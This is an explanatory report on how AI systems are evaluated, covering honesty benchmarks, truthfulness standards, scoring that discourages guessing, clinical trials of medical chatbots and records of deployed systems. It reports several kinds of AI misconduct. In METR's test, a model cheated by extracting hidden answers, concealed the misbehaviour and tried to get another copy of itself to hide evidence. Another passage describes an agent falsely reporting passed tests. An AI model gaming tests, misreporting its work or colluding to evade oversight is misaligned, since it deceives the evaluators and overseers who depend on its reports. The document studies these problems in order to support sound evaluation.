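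To check MASK's verdicts, the testers asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether the answers it gave under pressure were truthful. Its replies agreed with the verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. This gives the method some support, although the replies came from the same model that was being tested. The testers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdicts matched their labels in 86.4 per cent of cases.

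Some of the examples prompt the model to write text, such as a press statement or a grant proposal, that would deceive someone other than the user. It's debatable whether a model that drafts a client's false press release is lying or just doing a poor job as a ghostwriter. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their examples and don't check for it separately. A clinic should therefore care most about the cases in which the model deceives the person it is talking to.

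### When nobody can measure the belief

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, makes the same distinction between dishonesty and incompetence. A system is dishonest when it states something that it assesses to be false, and incompetent when it states something false that it assesses to be true. Researchers can sometimes work out what a model assesses to be true by examining its internal workings, but where they can't, the *Singapore Consensus* calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

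MASK needs only a model's answers, not access to its internals. It defines a model's belief as whatever the model answers consistently when asked neutral questions, which don't pressure it to answer otherwise. This is a reasonable working definition, but it assumes the questions really are neutral. If a vendor had trained its system to describe the vendor's drug as safe in every context, the neutral and pressured answers would match, and MASK would record a false claim of safety as an honest mistake.

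Agents raise a further problem because they report on what they have just done. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs software tests and reports that all of them passed, when the log shows a failure. The log proves that the report is false but not that the agent was dishonest. If the agent noted the failure in its written reasoning just before the report, the paper counts the report as an "honesty bug". Without such reasoning, or other good evidence of what the agent judged to be true, the paper treats the verdict as inconclusive.

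Xiao and colleagues offer a framework but no experiments, and they acknowledge that written reasoning is imperfect evidence. In one case they cite, a model tried to upload data to an outside server although its reasoning described replying without using any tools. Some commercial services also provide only a summary of the reasoning, which they don't accept as direct evidence. So many real disputes would probably end without a verdict on honesty, even when everyone agreed that the report was false.

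### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A system may also state something false without having a settled belief about it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. By MASK's rules, the model had no belief about the date, so none of its answers was a lie, but giving any date was hardly candid.

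Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. To avoid writing false statements, a model must in effect be able to distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

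Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers, since adding a few special tests for made-up facts would leave the incentive in place. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" nothing, but a wrong answer would cost

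t/(1 − t).

A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with exactly a 75 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3, or zero, so the model gains by answering only when it is surer than that.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 30. Model B guesses and gets 6 of them right.

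| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, "I don't know" | 70, 0, 30 | 76, 24, 0 |
| Accuracy-only score | 70 | 76 |
| Score at t = 0.5 (a wrong answer costs 1) | 70 | 52 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (a wrong answer costs 3) | 70 | 4 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (a wrong answer costs 9) | 70 | −140 |

A clinic can derive the threshold t from how bad it considers each kind of error. If a wrong renewal is 500 times as bad as a needless appointment, a wrong answer should lose 500 points, and t is 500/501. This is equivalent to referring any patient whose renewal has more than a 1 in 501 chance of being unsafe.

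*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns threshold scoring into a method of training. The model states a confidence p with each answer, and the software withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold, so one model can serve users with different thresholds. In one version, the training reward is

v − (p − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the squared error behind the Brier score.

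This reward barely penalises overconfidence at the very high thresholds that dangerous drugs require. If a model gives its answer a 99.9 per cent chance of being right when the true chance is 99.5 per cent, it loses an average of only 0.000016 points, but the clinic would be accepting a 1 in 200 risk of error while believing it was 1 in 1,000. A second version gives more weight to extreme thresholds and should penalise false near-certainty more heavily.

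Benchmarks and reward models both give AI models an incentive to sound sure, so changing the benchmarks alone would not remove it. Developers use reward models in training to grade answers roughly as people would. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

Threshold scoring discourages bluffing, but it can't detect lies because it records only whether an answer was right, wrong or missing. A model that knew the correct answer but gave a wrong one would lose the same points as one that guessed wrong.

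### How cheating distorts a competence score

Misconduct can also make it impossible to tell how capable a system is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same test software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

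| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so its rank among competing models also depends on the counting rule.

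The figures differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure (the usual rule), 67 per cent if the evaluator leaves those four tasks out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon under the usual rule and within it under the other two. Leaving tasks out is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed several of METR's most informative long tasks.

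For a buyer, METR's usual rule seems right. A prescription system that passes by finding the answer key has not shown that it can renew prescriptions, and it will have no answer key at the clinic. The rule probably understates capability, though, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them properly. The rule also applies only to cheating that the evaluator detects. If the evaluator in the example had missed two of the four cheats, the success rate would have been 60 per cent.

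Exploiting a bug isn't in itself a false statement, so a strict honesty test might not count it. But METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this was overt enough to catch. It says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected dishonesty is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator knows how good the detection is. METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

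A developer could also have good reason to hold back a model that has all the abilities it needs. Suppose a model does well at coding and diagnosis but, in internal tests, doesn't reliably stay within the permissions its developer gave it. Higher scores for coding or diagnosis would not remove this concern, so a developer that held the model back would in effect be applying a second standard alongside competence. This standard is different from honesty, since a model could exceed its permissions and truthfully report it.

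### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging an AI system by whether its statements are true, which avoids having to establish what the system believes. Its standard would penalise negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard ignores why the system made the statement, whereas penalties for human lying often depend on an intention to deceive.

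An evaluator first uses everything now known to judge whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, then asks whether current AI systems could have been expected to detect this from the information available at the time. If the clinic's record plainly showed an abnormal kidney result and comparable systems read it correctly, the prescription system's false report was negligent. If the laboratory had swapped two patients' samples, the report was false but not negligent. If a developer or owner should have given the system the relevant information but didn't, Evans and colleagues would hold that party responsible.

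Each system is judged against AI systems in general because a standard tied to its own ability would reward companies for deploying weak systems, or ones that only seemed weak. The standard therefore requires some competence as well as honesty, since a poor system that misreads a clear record states a negligent falsehood even if it is sincere.

| What the system states | MASK | Negligent-falsehood standard |
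|---|---|---|
| A falsehood that contradicts its own neutral answers | Lie | Violation, if current systems could have recognised it |
| A confident guess, false, with no settled belief | Not a lie | Usually a violation |
| A sincere error that comparable systems avoid | Not a lie | Violation |
| A sincere error that no current system could avoid | Not a lie | No violation |
| A truth that contradicts its own neutral answers | Lie | No violation |

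Evans and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on honesty alone. A developer could escape an honesty test by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. Responsibility for a falsehood could also be hard to assign in a network of systems, as when a company spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. And if training rewards both honesty and stating a useful falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood. Their standard would catch the falsehoods in all three cases, as long as the evaluators know the truth.

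Before deployment, they would have a certifier estimate how often a system states negligent falsehoods and search for its worst ones. After deployment, an adjudicator would examine statements that users had challenged. Both evaluations are necessary because test conversations never quite match real ones, and a system might be truthful with its testers but not with the public. An automatic check could handle most complaints, leaving full investigation for doubtful cases.

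A certifier shouldn't let many small inaccuracies count the same as one outright falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each statement an accuracy between 0 and 1 and scoring its falsity as

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ.

With a = 1, five slightly misleading statements, each with an accuracy of 0.8, total 1, the same as one completely false statement. With a = 3, the five total only 0.04, while the completely false statement still counts as 1.

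Calibration can't replace a separate honesty standard. A system could claim 90 per cent confidence in ten statements, nine that it knows are true and one that it knows is false. It would be perfectly calibrated, because nine of the ten are true, but it would still be presenting a statement it knows is false as probably true.

Evans and colleagues see political capture as the gravest danger. A government or other powerful group could appoint sympathetic judges to decide what counts as false, and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. The bias could last a long time if later judges followed the first rulings, or if AI judges were trained on them. Evans and colleagues would therefore concentrate on flagrant falsehoods, avoid relying heavily on precedent, and let a system express almost any view with suitable caveats. For example, a system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as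 long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

These limits would help, but a captured body could still decide which views need a caveat. The risk is smallest for statements that can be checked against a record, such as a kidney test result, and much greater for contested questions like the effects of a minimum wage. A clinic could adopt the standard for statements about its own patients' records without anyone setting up a general authority on truth.

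### The argument for two standards

Competence standards depend on the task and allow some rate of error. A clinic might accept one wrong renewal in 50 for hay-fever tablets but only one in 5,000 for a blood thinner. It would be odd to set a similar quota for lies, such as allowing one deliberately false report to the physician in 50 when the drug is harmless.

One reason is that a system can nearly always be honest. It may be unable to tell whether a drug is safe, but it can still report that it doesn't know. Evans and colleagues also think that it may be possible to build a fully honest system, but that no system that makes many statements will always be right.

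Another reason for a separate honesty standard is that the clinic's other safeguards depend on honest reports. For stable patients, physician review cuts the system's wrong renewals from 10 in 10,000 to 2, and the clinic allows 5. Suppose the system makes the same 10 errors but falsely reports normal test results for each of those patients, and the physician, who reads the report first, catches only 20 per cent of the errors. Then 8 wrong renewals get through, and the system fails. A test of the system without the physician would miss the difference, because the system's own error rate hasn't changed.

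The rule still can't apply everywhere, because fiction contains false statements and an AI player in a game of Werewolf has to hide its role. Xiao and colleagues therefore count a false report as an honesty bug only where the situation requires faithful communication. Evans and colleagues would also allow a few controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order. A workable rule would forbid lies wherever people rely on the system to inform them, which covers everything the prescription system tells a patient or physician.

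Nobody could certify that a system never lies. By the rule of three, a system that told no lies in 1,500 MASK examples could still lie in up to 0.2 per cent of similar cases. A ban on lying can work without such proof, as bans on fraud do, if each proven lie counts as a violation regardless of how honest the system is on average. But a certifier would still have to choose a detection limit, which would be much like a tolerated error rate.

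The difficulty of attributing belief is a stronger objection to the proposal. MASK's automated verdicts disagreed with human labels on about one example in seven. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in 27 per cent of examples from one that lies in 63 per cent. But if a system lied once in 1,000 answers, the test could not distinguish its lies from marking errors, and no fair tribunal would punish a company for one statement on such evidence. Negligence is the better test for individual statements because it requires no finding about belief. Belief tests are more useful before approval, when a high rate of lying under pressure would be a good reason to refuse a system that does well on everything else.

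A strict rule might also make systems evasive. MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, so a model could get a perfect honesty score by never answering. A vendor afraid of penalties could have its system fill every answer with caveats. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that don't do this, but a patient rarely chooses the clinic's software. A system could also leave the kidney result out of its report, which neither MASK nor the test by Xiao and colleagues would catch, because both check only explicit claims.

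Follow-up questions can expose some omissions. The physician, or a program acting for her, could ask whether anything in the record would make a careful doctor refuse the renewal. The system must then mention the kidney result, state a falsehood that an evaluator can check, or decline to answer. Declining would give her a reason to open the record.

The competence standard covers failures that the honesty standard does not, since it accounts for the harm of unhelpful answers. A system that referred every stable patient to a doctor would never need to lie, but it would cause 9,800 needless appointments in 10,000 requests.

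## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Most tests described so far give a system a task directly and score its answer. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the system and what to do with its reply, and both steps can go wrong. A patient who leaves out her most important symptom may get poor advice from a system that would have recognised her illness from a full description. A controlled trial measures how well people and AI perform together by assigning some people to work with the system and others without it.

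Suppose a doctor decides 80 per cent of cases correctly by herself, and a system decides 90 per cent correctly, with errors that are independent of hers. Let h be her accuracy and a the system's. When they disagree, let r be the chance that she accepts advice that would correct her, and w the chance that she accepts advice that would mislead her. Together they get a share

h + (1 − h)ar − h(1 − a)w

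of the cases right. If she takes the system's advice half the time, whether it is good or bad, the share is 85 per cent, which is better than she does alone but worse than the system does alone. To beat the system, she has to tell good advice from bad. If she accepts 90 per cent of the good corrections and only 10 per cent of the bad ones, the share rises to about 95 per cent. Several trials have found that people are poor at this.

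### The Oxford trial

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that tested whether this helps.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best choice for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that fitted each scenario. A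 participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on that list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers), or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a participant involved.

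| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

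The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43 per cent of all responses to that question were right, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among five options. With 600 responses per group, each of these comparisons has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the chatbots could have helped or hurt a little without the trial detecting it.

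The models had an easier task alone than the participants did with them, because the researchers pasted in a complete description written by doctors. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this is a general fault in medical tests of LLMs, which skip the "preformulation gap" between a patient's vague or mistaken account of a problem and a description that a clinician can use. The control group is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot, since they would probably use a search engine otherwise.

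### Where the information was lost

The table shows two drops of similar size. The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69 per cent of the time in conversation. Participants then left out many of the correct suggestions, and fewer than 35 per cent of their final answers named a relevant condition.

To explain the first loss, the researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

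The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. Another two wrote at length about a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

In the most alarming case, two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one told to seek emergency care said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a medically important difference. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists very different answers to slightly different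 questions as one of the trial's three main problems. In this case, the model's more serious fault was to reassure the first participant without asking how the headache began, as a doctor presumably would have.

The second loss happened when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct (32.3 to 35.9). Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct (36.3 to 41.4). Picking from the suggestions at random would have done nearly as well. One participant held back a symptom to test the model's answer. Another explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

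### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether a developer could have predicted these results without recruiting anyone. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark. The models usually scored above the 60 per cent pass mark, but their scores had little relation to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of participants who used it got the matching scenario right.

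The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time. Their behaviour was also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

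A simulation could exaggerate everyone's performance and still be useful if it identified which scenarios were hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line relating simulated scores to human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people also scored 10 points higher. For choosing an action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming a condition, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not usefully predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

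With only ten scenarios per model, these slopes are imprecise, and a better-designed simulated patient might do better. GPT-4o was instructed to keep its messages short and simple, but it was not trained to leave out the symptoms that real people forget. A vendor that relies on simulated patients should first show that they fail in the same situations as real patients.

### Would newer models change the result?

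The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were already old when the results were published, and some of its findings may well be out of date. The three models alone chose the right action only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, which limited how much they could help anyone. A newer model could also be more consistent and offer one well-supported suggestion instead of two or three of mixed quality.

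Other findings depend less on the model's medical knowledge. People using a better model still won't know which symptoms matter and will still have to decide whether to follow its advice. But the model could help with both, for example by first asking whether a headache came on suddenly. It could also make things worse by giving longer answers. *CARE-Bench* describes replies to vague questions that mix self-care advice, emergency warnings and further questions, so that the user can't tell which to act on first. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users.

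A repeat of the trial with current models would answer much of this, but there doesn't yet seem to be one. Newer studies tend not to include members of the public. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated cases. That result is compatible with missing up to 45 per cent of such emergencies, and no patient had to describe the symptoms. In one part of *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 served as the triage tool, the simulated patient and the judge. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests whether models like those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions first. This is the right behaviour to test, but the paper doesn't show what users do with the questions. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots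 for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, mostly based on what people said they did or intended to do.

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's researchers, compares such testing with the clinical trials required for new medicines. The Oxford trial suggests that tests based on written scenarios, at least, can be run quickly enough to meet the objection that models change too fast for trials. It collected its data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all. The doctors' time and the software cost extra, and a repeat would need new scenarios because the old ones are public and models may have trained on them. Even so, a large developer could easily afford a trial like this before each major release.

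### Doctors with an assistant

In early studies, AI gave medical professionals little or no help, even though they know which symptoms matter and might be expected to use it better than the public does. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which tested physicians' diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4, as evidence that language models did not improve physicians' reasoning. They also describe a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. In another study, physicians with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than those without one, and the model alone outperformed both groups.

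The gap persists with newer models. In the NOHARM study, generalist physicians who had help from GPT-5.4 scored below frontier models working alone. But all these tests used prepared cases, in which the system receives the same facts as the doctor. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient and notice things that never reach the system, so a doctor who overrules it may be right more often than these tests suggest.

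### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant in live use at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and reads the notes as the officer fills them in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

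Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with access and 18,990 visits to 49 without. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Kind of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
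|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent intervals. The last two columns imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but still leaves an error in nearly half of visits.

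The larger effects came after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left a red warning unresolved. The results therefore reflect both the software and this management campaign, and a clinic that bought only the software might see effects closer to those in the first month. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Correct advice from an AI system is of little use if it doesn't reach the clinician, as one case from the first month shows. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Red warnings were not yet reliably visible on the clinicians' screens, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

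Physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance. Random disagreement would normally hide a difference between groups rather than create one. A greater concern is that the physicians saw only the notes, because clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer.

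### The 2026 trial of patient outcomes

A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. *Nature Medicine* published the results in the summer of 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

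Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw rates slightly favour the control group but the adjusted result favours the tool, which can happen because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison partly reflects where patients were treated.

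The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent reliably would take about 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

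Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with a diagnosis she would have missed in a child who may now need surgery. Her account is consistent with the trial, since a tool could help a few patients a great deal without measurably changing a 2 per cent failure rate.

### Better notes or better care?

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records again preferred the AI group's notes. The odds that a note contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34), and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36). But the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions such as the correct use of antibiotics, where the odds ratio was 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55).

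*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper, reports a study in Kano, Nigeria, designed to separate the quality of notes from the quality of care. In the study, 21 community health workers wrote a plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, of which 491 had a properly randomised comparison.

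Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. After feedback, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added urine and anaemia tests that turned out negative and did not find significantly more cases.

This makes it harder to take the error reductions in Nairobi at face value, since they were also measured by reading notes. It doesn't refute them, because the Nigerian workers had different training, the model there advised on a finished plan, and Penda put much more effort into fitting its tool to the clinic. On the present evidence, AI Consult clearly improves the record of a visit, but its effect on the patient is probably small and may be zero.

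Both projects also found that professionals judged AI advice poorly. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and picked those that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than would be expected by chance. In Nairobi, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92 per cent at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5 per cent of cases, and the experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4 per cent.

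A clinic with an AI prescription system should therefore measure the share of errors that its reviewing physician catches. The earlier example used an assumed rate of 80 per cent for wrong renewals. The clinic could check this rate by mixing renewals known to be wrong into the physician's queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching the pharmacy, and counting how many she approves.

### Rare harms, long use and lost skill

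Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they attributed to the tool. By the rule of three, finding none in 4,693 patients is still consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 1,560, which would mean some 250 seriously harmed patients across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The researchers call the assistance "safe" in the abstract, but in the discussion they warn against reading the lack of an observed difference as proof of equal safety. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

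Fourteen days is also too short to observe a missed cancer or the slow effects of badly controlled blood pressure. A trial tests only one version of a system, here GPT-4o as it stood in May 2025, and the clinic may have replaced that version before the results appear.

Using an AI tool for a long time could change its users. In the first Penda study, the share of AI-group visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed at 45 to 50 per cent in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, but clinicians could also have been learning to write notes that don't trigger warnings. Agweyu and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that relying on the tool for years could erode clinicians' skills.

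A trial that ends while everyone still has the tool can't show whether clinicians have improved or become more dependent on it. Researchers would have to take the tool away for a while and see how clinicians do without it. Penda can already do this by running AI Consult silently, so that it records the warnings it would have given without showing them to anyone. If experienced users kept their low rate of red warnings while the warnings were hidden, and physicians who examined the same patients agreed that the care was good, that would be fair evidence that the users had learned something.

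## Records of systems in use

A trial ends after a few weeks or months, but a system in service produces evidence for as long as people use it. A fleet of driverless taxis drives more miles in a month than most developers could afford to drive in a test, and a prescription service treats patients whom no trial would have enrolled. These records describe ordinary use directly, so evaluators don't have to guess how well test results apply to it. However, nobody assigns the cases at random, and the company that runs the system usually keeps the records.

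### What a record needs

A record of a system in use needs a count of exposures, the occasions on which the system could have failed. Suppose a clinic learns that its prescription system made two wrong renewals in its first six months. The known failure rate is 0.4 per cent if the system handled 500 requests, but 0.01 per cent if it handled 20,000.

The rate also needs a fair comparison. In the earlier example, the unreviewed system made twice as many wrong renewals for stable patients as the clinic's doctors did. Someone who compared its rate with the doctors' rate for sicker patients would conclude that the system was five times as safe as the doctors.

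A reference standard then determines which outcomes count as failures. Some failures, such as a dented car, are easy to recognise, but others can go unnoticed for months, as when a patient keeps taking a drug she should have stopped and feels no different.

Reporting also has to be complete. A patient who has a bad reaction may call her own doctor, who never tells the clinic. If only one failure in four is recorded, two recorded wrong renewals mean that about eight occurred. Missing reports distort comparisons most, because the share of failures that goes unreported is seldom the same on both sides.

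In 2021, Wong and colleagues used hospital records to check an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record software, had supplied the alarm to hundreds of American hospitals. The company had reported a discrimination score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found a score of 0.63. Part of the drop may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis. The alarm went off for 18 per cent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. The researchers could count the missed cases because they had records of every patient. A hospital that reviewed only the alarms would have found many false ones but none of the missed cases.

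### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares the taxis' crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. The data on the taxis' crashes come from reports that federal rules require operators to file, and Waymo supplied the mileage.

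The comparison uses a human crash rate matched to the locations, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's record. This matching can change the conclusion. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, 1 on freeways and 2 overall. A taxi fleet that drives only in the city and has 2 per million miles would look no better than the overall human rate, although it crashes half as often as people do on the same streets.

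The human and Waymo crash rates also have to be measured in the same unit. If 100 human-driven cars travel a million miles each and have 50 two-car crashes with each other, there is one crash for every two million miles but one crashed car for every million. A collision between a Waymo and another car adds one Waymo to the count, so the comparable human rate is crashed cars per mile. Using crashes per mile instead would halve the human rate in this example and make Waymo's rate look twice as high by comparison.

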